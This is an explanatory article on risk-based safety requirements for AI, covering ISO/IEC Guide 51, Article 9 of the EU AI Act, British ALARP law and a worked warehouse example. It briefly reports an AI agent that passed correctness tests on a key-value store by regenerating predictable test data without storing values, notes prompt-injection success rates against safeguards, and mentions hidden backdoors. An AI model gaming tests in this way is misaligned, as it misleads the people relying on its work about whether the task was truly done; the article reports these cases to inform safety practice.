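# Risk-based safety requirements for AI systems: tolerable risk, residual risk and proportionate mitigation

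## What a risk-based safety requirement is

A risk-based safety requirement obliges the maker or operator of a system to reduce its risk to a tolerable level, though not to eliminate it. It calls for more safeguards where the possible harm is greater. Standards for machinery, lifts and medical devices have long worked this way, and the European Union took the same approach in its AI Act of 2024. *Risk levels*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation. For example, providers of spam filters have almost no duties under the Act, while providers of credit-scoring systems must pass a conformity assessment before selling them.

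The alternative to a risk-based requirement is a prescriptive rule, which requires the same device or dimension of every product, such as a rule that every vehicle must carry a horn. Such a rule is easy to check, but it will be too strict for some products and too lax for others, and it cannot cover a product that its drafters did not foresee.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These international associations of national standards bodies wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards for particular products.

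In a hypothetical warehouse, one hundred workers share the floor with goods vehicles that an AI system guides. Guide 51 defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here a heavy moving vehicle. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the same vehicle would pose very little risk in an empty building.

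ISO/IEC split the probability into three elements: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Workers in the warehouse step into a vehicle's path 10,000 times a year, which is their exposure. The AI detector that should notice them misses 1 person in 10,000, and each miss is a hazardous event. After most misses the worker jumps aside or gets away with an injury, but 1 miss in 100 kills. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of deaths:

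10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.01 deaths a year

That is one death in a century, on average. If all 100 workers cross equally often, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this way in any given year. This calculation covers only deaths; broken legs have a different severity and require a separate calculation.

*Inherent risk* is the risk before any safeguard, and *residual risk* is what remains once the safeguards are in place. The distinction depends on what counts as a safeguard. In this example, the AI detector counts as part of the vehicle because the vehicle could not drive among people without one, so the inherent risk is the 1 in 10,000. The operator then fits every vehicle with a scanner that works independently of the AI and stops the vehicle when anything comes too close. The scanner fails 1 time in 100. A worker can now die only if the detector and the scanner fail at the same time.

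| | Detector only | Detector and scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Steps into a vehicle's path, per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times nothing stops the vehicle, per year | 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Risk of death per worker per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The hundredfold improvement is correct only if the two devices fail for unrelated reasons. If dust can block both, the scanner will tend to fail when the detector does, and the true risk is between the figures in the two columns.

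Neither column reaches zero, and ISO/IEC do not require zero. They define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and *tolerable risk* as the level of risk that people accept in a particular context, given society's current values. (Laws often say "acceptable", which means the same thing in Guide 51.) The public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. They would rather drop the word where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

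ISO/IEC give no figure for tolerable risk. They list what may determine the level: the values of society, the search for a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as suitability for purpose and cost-effectiveness. They do not rank these, although the items can easily conflict. They also call for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes a lower risk affordable, so an unchanged vehicle that passed ten years ago might fail today.

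### Whose risk?

Managers often use "risk" in another sense. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guidelines numbered ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good, bad or both, and the guidelines concern risks that organisations face. The final draft of the companion vocabulary, ISO's *Risk management* (2021), bases the criteria for judging a risk on the organisation's objectives and circumstances. It also states that a threat to one party may be an opportunity for another.

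For the company that runs the warehouse, risk in this sense includes a jump in demand or a rival's bankruptcy. A worker's death also counts, but because it affects the company's objectives. Those objectives can include health and safety, so a conscientious company may well make the same decisions under either definition. But the definitions can also lead to different decisions. For example, if the company insures itself against claims by injured workers, it reduces its own risk without making the workers any safer.

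*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys unsolved problems with the most advanced general-purpose models. It keeps the order of steps in ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 on content. It counts as mitigation only what makes a harm less likely or less severe, which excludes accepting the risk and passing it on through insurance or other means.

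European officials ran into the same difference when they needed technical standards to support the AI Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that existing international work on AI tended to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The European standards bodies have since drafted their own standard, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), which uses Guide 51's definition of risk and excludes risks faced by organisations. The German edition of the draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November 2026.

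The draft *AI Risk Management* changes the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights, even when it causes no loss. For example, someone who looks at another person's private data without consent has interfered with the right to privacy, whether or not any loss follows. Damage to property or the environment counts only where it can injure people or interfere with their rights. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, so two providers of similar systems could both follow it and tolerate different amounts of risk.

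### The assessment loop

Applying a risk-based requirement means repeatedly assessing and reducing risk. ISO/IEC describe this process for products in general. Sometimes a standards committee carries it out for a whole industry, covering hazards it already knows, and manufacturers follow the resulting standard. Otherwise, the manufacturer carries it out. The EU AI Act requires much the same process for systems it classes as high-risk, and the current wording is in *Article 9* of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

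The supplier begins by stating who will use the product, who else it may affect, what it is for, and how people will predictably misuse it. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from ordinary human behaviour. For example, workers who are late for a break will cut across the vehicle lanes, and someone will eventually hang a coat over a sensor, so the supplier has to plan for both.

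This step is much harder for a general-purpose model because people can use it for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues judge that the methods for anticipating misuse of such models are immature. A model's capabilities depend on its prompts, the tools it can use and the product around it, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

The next step is to list the hazards over the product's whole life, from installation to disposal. In the warehouse, these include collisions, falling loads, and a vehicle restarting while a technician is working underneath it. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) adds recommendations to Guide 51 for places where people and machines work together.

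The maker then estimates the risk from each hazard, as in the sum above, using a count of crossings on the floor and a miss rate measured in tests. The accident record is a poor substitute for these measurements because, as ISO/IEC warn, a short or empty record does not necessarily mean a low risk. In the warehouse example, at 0.01 deaths a year, the chance of ten years without a death is about 90%. If the detector's miss rate were ten times higher, that chance would still be about 37%.

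After estimating a risk, the maker compares the estimate with a *risk acceptance criterion*, the rule that separates tolerable risks from the rest. The criterion must be set beforehand, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the estimate can choose one that the product passes. Ziosi and colleagues therefore place it in the planning stage, before any risk analysis. Under Article 9, providers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined in advance. The developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which particular safeguards are required. These thresholds do not directly express an amount of risk.

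If the risk is too high, the maker adds a safeguard and estimates the risk again. The second estimate must also cover any hazards the safeguard creates. For example, a vehicle that brakes hard at every shadow may throw its load onto the floor or a worker. ISO/IEC tell drafters to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk.

Under Article 9, the provider must then find the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because several small risks can add up to a large one. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall risk is not acceptable.

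The provider has to keep collecting data from use and repeat the process for as long as the system is in service. If the warehouse changes its shifts and workers cross the lanes 20,000 times a year, twice as often as before, the risk doubles even though the software is the same.

### Which safeguards come first

Several measures might bring a risk under the criterion, and ISO/IEC rank them in order of preference. The maker should first look for a safer design that removes the hazard or reduces the risk through how the product itself works. Where design cannot reasonably do enough, the maker should next use guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last, and it may not replace either of the others.

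The reason is that protection inherent in the product's design is likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can break or be bypassed, and instructions help only if people follow them.

In the warehouse, a footbridge over the vehicle lanes would be a design measure, as would a top speed too low for a collision to kill anyone. The scanner is a protective device, and warning signs are information. Under this order, the operator should have considered the footbridge and the speed limit before buying any scanners.

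The safer design does not always have the larger calculated risk reduction. Suppose the footbridge eliminates nine in ten crossings. Expected deaths then fall tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001 a year, whereas the scanner was expected to cut them a hundredfold. But the scanner achieves that reduction only as long as somebody cleans its lens and nobody switches it off to save time. The two can also be combined, which lowers expected deaths to 0.00001 a year.

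AI models fit these categories only loosely. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to safer design, a filter on the model's answers works like a guard, and a usage policy counts as information.

EU lawmakers put the same three kinds of measure into Article 9, but it is debatable whether they also ranked them. VDE finds no ranking in the article, only in the draft European standard. The article's wording does seem to imply one, because providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and use mitigation and control measures for the risks they cannot eliminate.

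There are five main views on where the criterion for tolerable risk should come from. The first is that makers should keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, a test known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The second is to set a numerical limit in advance, and the third is to require only that a system be no worse than what it replaces. The fourth is to require stricter safeguards where the possible harm is greater, using integrity levels (grades of reliability for safety functions) for products and capability thresholds for general-purpose models. The fifth is that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Supporters of these views disagree about whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough, who may decide how much of it others bear, and whether developers must prove safety before release or keep risk under control throughout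 use.

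## Why some risk always remains

Safeguards can reduce the chance of a fatal vehicle collision in a warehouse, but only removing the vehicles eliminates it. Collisions have several separate causes, and a safeguard against one often does little about the others. For example, a better camera doesn't help if the vehicle's instructions are wrong.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

The developers of the vehicles' AI detector trained it on a large set of labelled images instead of writing rules for what a person looks like. Some images with a person in them are almost identical to images without one. For example, a worker in a dark coat crouching behind a pallet can look just like a shadow. More training data would reduce the errors, but no amount of data would let the detector distinguish two scenes that look the same to the camera.

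The detector gives each scene a score, and the vehicle stops if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer people but causes more stops for empty lanes. Suppose the scores for empty lanes follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores for lanes with a person in them follow a bell curve centred on 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. To miss only 1 person in 10,000, the operator must set the threshold at about 2.3, and about 1.1% of empty lanes will score above it. If the vehicles pass an empty lane a million times a year, they will make about 11,000 false stops.

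False stops are dangerous too. A car that brakes suddenly for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, and a hard stop in the warehouse may throw a load onto someone. The table uses an assumed rate of one worker killed per 10 million false stops. As before, workers step into a vehicle's path 10,000 times a year, and 1 miss in 100 is fatal.

| People missed | False stops per year | Deaths per year from misses | Deaths per year from false stops | Total |
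|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 41,000 | 0.001 | 0.0041 | 0.0051 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 106,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0106 | 0.0107 |

The setting that misses the fewest people is about twice as dangerous as the one above it. A better detector would move the two curves further apart and lower every total, but as long as the curves overlap, the miss rate can reach zero only if the vehicles never move.

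Safeguards on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) involve the same trade-off. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents that act in the physical world, cites evidence from software agents that blocking unsafe actions can also prevent an agent from completing its task.

Switching off an AI system can itself be dangerous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose controller would be dangerous to switch off mid-journey. The paper therefore calls for a backup system that can bring the car to a safe state, but the backup can also fail.

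### Situations and requirements that nobody thought of

A miss rate measured in tests holds only for conditions like those tested. The operator may have tested the detector on workers in every kind of company clothing, but probably not on a worker carrying a large mirror.

People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations.

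A system can also do exactly what its developers asked and still cause harm, because they left something out. A vehicle that must stop whenever it detects a person will stop even in front of a fire exit while people are trying to get out.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones the *model gap*, and the difference between the written requirements and what people actually want the *requirement gap*. Its main example involves both. Someone asked an AI agent to speed up a key-value store, which is a database that saves a value under a name and returns it later. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test data were predictable, so the program regenerated them whenever a test read them.

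The specification did not include the requirement that a store must keep what its users put into it. Realistic test data would have exposed the trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, developers can never certify that their list of requirements is complete, although they can add to it as they discover more. People often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the general rule behind it. They also find out what they want by watching the system work. For example, a company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after its AI agent has paid one out. Requirements can also conflict, as when a system must both respond within a strict time limit and encrypt every request, and nobody has said which matters more.

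### Attackers and trusting users

A safeguard's error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well it will resist attack, because attackers deliberately look for its weak spots. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its public release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of the release.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five kinds of safeguard that developers now use against the most dangerous misuse, such as getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers filter the training data, train the model further to behave safely, monitor its use, control who has access, and evaluate the model before deployment to decide on what terms to release it.

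Safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, remain unreliable against skilled attackers. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that these attacks had become less successful over time, but that sophisticated attackers who had 10 attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, that result would mean a chance of about 6.7% per attempt. The safeguard would stop 93% of attempts, but an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer could cut the attacker off after two attempts, that chance would be 13%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because attackers learn from their failures and so real attempts are not independent. They still give developers a reason to limit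 the number of attempts as well as improve the filter.

The successor to the November 2025 update came to a similar conclusion, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*: technical safeguards are improving, but people can still circumvent them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are particularly vulnerable.

Well-meaning users add to the risk when they trust a system too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's results without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts them. Someone who has received a hundred correct answers in a row, for example, is probably less likely to check the next one. According to heise online's summary of the 2026 report's initial findings, dependence on AI tools encourages this bias and weakens critical thinking. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks,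 and Safeguards* notes the same report's warning that current systems can fail unpredictably, for instance by fabricating information.

In the warehouse, only 1 miss in 100 is fatal, partly because workers usually jump aside. If the vehicles stop for them every day for years, the workers may no longer look. If 1 miss in 20 is then fatal, expected deaths with the detector alone rise from 0.01 to 0.05 a year, even though the detector works as well as before. A more reliable detector could make workers less likely to look, and they would then lose part of the benefit of its reliability.

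### Why layers do not multiply to zero

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers combine several, a strategy known as *defence in depth*. The earlier figure for the detector and scanner together is based on the assumption that their failures are unrelated.

Without that assumption, the formula is:

P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(scanner fails, given that the detector has failed)

The second factor equals the scanner's ordinary failure rate only if the failures are independent. The scanner in the warehouse fails 1% of the time overall, but suppose it fails in 5% of the cases that the detector misses. Expected deaths are then:

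10,000 × 1/10,000 × 5/100 × 1/100 = 0.0005 deaths a year

Spread over 100 workers, that is a risk of 5 in 1,000,000 each, five times the figure that assumes independence.

Testing the two devices separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose the air is dusty a tenth of the time, and the scanner fails in 5.5% of cases in dusty air and 0.5% in clear air, which averages out at 1%. If nine in ten of the detector's misses also happen in dusty air, the scanner fails in 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 5% of those misses. An engineer who tested each device alone would correctly report failure rates of 1 in 10,000 for the detector and 1 in 100 for the scanner, but multiplying them would understate how often both fail together by a factor of five.

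Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and it limits how much extra layers can reduce risk. If 1 in every 1,000 detector misses happens in smoke so thick that every optical device fails, adding more of them can never bring the risk per worker below 1 in 10 million.

It helps to use devices that work in different ways. Dalrymple and colleagues mention cars that detect objects by laser, camera and radar, and AI systems that use several models to screen for malicious inputs. These models may be less diverse than they look, since they may have learned from similar data. Krentsel and colleagues similarly argue that adding more AI agents to review code cannot eliminate the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. For example, ten reviewers given the original specification of the key-value store might all have approved the version that saved no data.

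Attackers who get past a model's safety training are on average more skilled than those who do not, so they are also more likely to get past the monitoring. A developer who measures each safeguard's failure rate across all attackers and multiplies the two rates will underestimate the risk that an attacker gets past both.

Layers are still worth having. Even if the scanner fails in 5% of the cases the detector misses, adding it cuts the risk by a factor of 20 compared with using the detector alone.

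### Can proof remove the risk?

Some researchers think AI safety relies far too much on testing and should rely on mathematical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*. Testing can find failures but cannot show that none are left. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a research nonprofit, also argues that testing cannot rule out important classes of problems. A model could even contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A proof can cover every input, including ones no tester would think of.

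A guaranteed safe system needs three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model, and others can check this certificate.

For the warehouse, the world model would include the vehicle's braking distance and the ways people can move. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including everything people might do, without predicting what they will do. If the model allows for a worker running in any direction at any moment, the proof also covers a worker who does something foolish.

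Proofs of this kind now take much less work to produce. Verifying software used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

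The project began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into statements about all inputs under 64 megabytes. For each of 239 entry points, Claude then proved that the program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Testing could not have covered all these inputs, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

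*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for one project. Nobody has to read them, because the small core of a proof-checking program called Rocq checks every step. But people do have to read the statements that Claude proved and decide whether they were the right ones to prove.

Some risks can be eliminated. Within the modelled conditions, these proofs rule out the failures they cover, such as a crash caused by an input under the limit.

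But the proofs cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a processor design, and they assume that the processor and the Linux operating system behave as modelled. They do not cover other entry points into the same libraries. A program that returns the wrong answer without signalling an error would also meet the conditions, unless one of its assertions caught the mistake.

Some of these limits are temporary. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering a Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. Others will remain, because a proof that assumes the memory chips work will not apply when one fails.

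An assumption in a proof can also hide a bug. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes such a bug in a system that produces cryptographic evidence that other software ran correctly. Two companies had proved that the system's versions of 62 processor instructions followed the official specification, but standard tests exposed an error in one of them, a jump instruction. The specification requires the last bit of the target address to be set to zero, and the design omitted this step. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the address was already divisible by four, which excluded every case in which the omission mattered. Gunton thinks the practical impact may be small, because ordinary software almost never uses such addresses.

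Physical systems require more assumptions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes RoboGuard, which protects robots against malicious plans. A trusted language model translates safety rules into formal logic, and RoboGuard constructs a controller that reconciles the plan with those rules. If the language model mistranslates a rule, the robot will follow the incorrect version.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, and they give a simple formula. If a proof covers *n* steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, the system will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least:

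(1 − ε)ⁿ

If *ε* is one in a million, this guarantees 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. The system may well do better, since an error in the model does not always lead to harm.

They reply to critics that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. They also recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is wrong. This is a good argument for using proofs where possible, but they do not promise zero risk. Their definition of a guarantee includes an upper limit on the probability of harm, based on criteria that society should ideally choose collectively.

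Safety is hardest to prove for general-purpose models. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require defining "harmful" and modelling what happens to the people who follow the advice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not provide strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that there are also mathematical limits on certifying that an AI system complies with a policy, and favours verifying individual outputs over characterising all valid behaviour.

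Proof looks more promising for the software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, or that access controls strictly limit what a process can read. It concludes that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure substantial parts of the vulnerable components. The Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at the British research agency ARIA, has moved in the same direction. It initially concentrated on controlling physical systems, but now aims to build a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and will demonstrate them in cybersecurity (ARIA, 2025).

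In the warehouse, proving that the software never commands a speed above walking pace would be very useful, and much easier than proving that the detector recognises every person, but worn brakes would still be a hazard.

### "Cannot be zero" does not mean "need not be lower"

Nothing is perfectly safe, and people sometimes cite this to defend a risk, but it doesn't tell us whether the risk should be lower. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theoretical understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, a roughly sixtyfold improvement, even though no bridge can be perfectly safe.

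An operator cannot justify stopping at a particular level of risk by saying that some risk always remains, because that is as true when the risk of death is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in 1,000,000. The operator needs a further reason, for example that the next safeguard would cost far more than the harm it would prevent.

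## Reducing risk until more would be out of proportion

Once a maker has met a fixed limit on risk, nothing obliges it to go further, even if the next safeguard would cost almost nothing. British safety law instead applies ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it for as long as that is reasonable. This rule can require a cheap safeguard when the risk is already small, but not a very expensive one when the risk is larger.

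### From a coal mine to three bands

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal in England decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road in a mine secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner who failed to do so was liable unless he could prove that avoiding the failure had not been "reasonably practicable".

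Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. He was excused only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

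This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The owner must adopt a safeguard even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and can leave it out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The owner also has to prove the disproportion, so if the evidence is unclear, the safeguard is still required.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is the main law on workplace safety in Great Britain, and it obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), considers that this phrase and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) call for the same tests. HSE says that employers whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, and that they should address cyberattacks in doing so.

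By itself, the Edwards test might let a very dangerous activity continue if making it safer were expensive enough. HSE therefore applies it within a framework of three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable, and the operator must reduce it or stop the activity, whatever the cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if it is ALARP. A risk in the lowest band is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually press for further reductions unless a reasonable measure is readily available. HSE has suggested numbers for the borders between the bands.

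HSE first worked out this framework for nuclear power stations. In its revised document on the tolerability of nuclear risk, HSE noted that regulators were increasingly applying the approach to other major industrial risks, but that the limits need not be the same for each. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) extended the framework to other industries and reported that consultation respondents had accepted it as universally applicable. HSE now describes its 2001 guidelines for inspectors as historical, but the statutory duty they explain is still in force.

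### One scanner or two?

In the warehouse, the AI detector alone leaves 0.01 expected deaths a year, and a scanner on every vehicle lowers this to 0.0001. Over ten years, the scanners avert:

(0.01 − 0.0001) × 10 = 0.099 deaths

To compare this benefit with the scanners' price, the operator needs a monetary value for each death averted. The value is for small reductions in risk to many people, none of whom can know whether they will be the one saved, and not for any particular worker's life. At an illustrative £2 million per death averted, the scanners are worth 0.099 × £2,000,000 = £198,000. If they cost £150,000 for the whole fleet, including maintenance, the operator must fit them. There is no need to consider gross disproportion, because the cost is below the benefit.

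The operator could then fit a second, identical set. If all the devices fail independently, expected deaths fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001 a year, which averts about 0.00099 deaths over ten years. That benefit is worth about £2,000. The second set costs about 76 times as much, so the operator can decline to fit it.

For the many cases that are less clear, HSE uses a *disproportion factor*, the highest ratio of cost to benefit that still counts as reasonable. HSE has no formula for setting the factor, but it reports rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE thinks the factor should rise with the risk, but no court has ruled authoritatively on this.

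The table shows the most that the operator would have to spend on each set.

| Value of averting a death | Disproportion factor | First set of scanners | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 1 | £99,000 | £990 |
| £1 million | 3 | £297,000 | £2,970 |
| £2 million | 1 | £198,000 | £1,980 |
| £2 million | 3 | £594,000 | £5,940 |
| £2 million | 10 | £1,980,000 | £19,800 |
| £5 million | 10 | £4,950,000 | £49,500 |

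At £150,000, the first set is compulsory in every row except the top one, and the second set is never compulsory. Even with a factor of 10, averting a death would have to be valued at about £15 million before the operator had to buy the second set. The assumptions matter more when the price is closer to the benefit. If the first set cost £500,000 and averting a death were valued at £2 million, the operator would have to buy it with a factor of 3 but not with a factor of 1.

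HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives 2003 values of £1,336,800 for a death and £20,500 for a serious injury. The deaths averted by the first set of scanners would be worth about £132,000, less than the scanners' price. But HSE also expects the operator to count injuries. If 1 miss in 10 causes a serious injury, the scanners avert about one such injury over the ten years, which raises the total benefit to about £153,000, just above the price. An operator who counted only deaths and ignored the disproportion factor would wrongly conclude that the scanners were optional.

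The operator may count the cost of installation, maintenance and any work lost because the vehicles stop more often, but must subtract savings, such as those from fewer damaged goods. It may also count the cost of a shutdown, although HSE expects it to keep this low, for example by fitting the scanners during planned maintenance. It may not argue that it cannot afford the scanners, because a company close to bankruptcy owes its workers the same protection as a rich competitor does.

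The result also depends on the starting point, which HSE tells its staff to take as the present situation. Once the first set of scanners is in place, the second costs £150,000 for a benefit of about £2,000. But if an operator with no scanners assessed both sets together, the cost would be £300,000 and the benefit just under £200,000. That is a ratio of about 1.5, so with a factor of 3 the pair would pass. The second set would pass only because the first provides nearly all the benefit. It is therefore sensible to compare the cost and benefit of each addition separately as well.

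HSE usually expects anyone who argues that a measure costs too much to provide a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether changing the doubtful inputs changes the answer. In the warehouse, the most doubtful input is the assumption that the detector and scanner fail independently. If the scanner fails in 5% of the cases that the detector misses, 0.0005 deaths a year remain after the first set of scanners is installed. Even a perfect additional safeguard would avert only 0.005 deaths in ten years, worth £10,000. A second set of scanners at £150,000 would still be out of proportion, but with a factor of 3, a £20,000 sensor that works in dust might be compulsory.

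Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits in later years, has a smaller effect. At HSE's maximum rate of 1.5% a year for safety benefits, the £198,000 falls to about £183,000.

### Where the calculation stops

Most British employers never do these calculations. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE can decide the great majority of cases by referring to established good practice, and it uses more formal methods, including cost-benefit analysis, for complex, novel or very hazardous situations. If scanners were already good practice for such vehicles, the operator would have to fit them regardless of any calculation, unless it proved that an alternative was at least as effective. HSE also warns that a practice followed throughout an industry is not necessarily good practice.

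Employers have less established practice to refer to for AI than for older machinery. HSE hopes that as benchmarks develop, AI risk will stop being novel and employers will manage it like any other. Until then, more AI cases will need an explicit argument about risk and cost, even though the figures for that argument are likely to be weakest in those cases.

HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283, because the explosion will almost certainly never happen. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 on eliminating the risk.

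If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be £9.3 million. An analyst who has never seen such an explosion may find it hard to tell the two chances apart. HSE accepts that inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more, and does not find a calculation compelling if the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor. It also thinks the judgement should reflect society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A calculation alone cannot show that a risk is ALARP, and it can never justify an intolerable risk.

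The main attraction of ALARP is that it lets the people who know the system decide how to reduce its risks. HSE calls this goal-setting law, because the Act states what employers must achieve but not how, and argues that this leaves room for new technology. The duty also becomes stricter when safeguards become cheaper, without any change in the law.

A drawback of this flexibility is that similar risks can be treated differently. An old installation may lawfully be more dangerous than a new one, because adding a safeguard after construction costs more and leaves fewer years in which it can prevent harm. Whoever weighs the risk against the cost usually also pays for the safeguard, and so has a reason to underestimate the risk. The burden of proof and the disproportion factor offset this bias, but only if someone checks the estimate.

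### Article 9, clause by clause

In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not mention cost or use the words "reasonably practicable".

Paragraph 2 covers known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, but the drafting is untidy. Point (d) calls for measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only the intended purpose, while paragraph 5 refers to the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2. A provider who planned no safeguards against foreseeable misuse would have to rely on point (d) and argue that paragraph 5 does not require them.

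Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by giving adequate technical information. This limit may simply divide responsibility between the provider and its customers. For example, the detector's provider can retrain it and publish its miss rate in dusty air, but cannot build a footbridge in a customer's warehouse.

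The narrower reading fits better with the rest of Article 9 than a broader one, which would exclude any risk that a provider cannot reasonably reduce. The provider could then leave those risks out of the residual risk, but a judgement about overall residual risk would mean little without the risks that are hardest to reduce. Providers can also reduce almost any risk to some extent by giving information, if only by telling customers where not to use the system.

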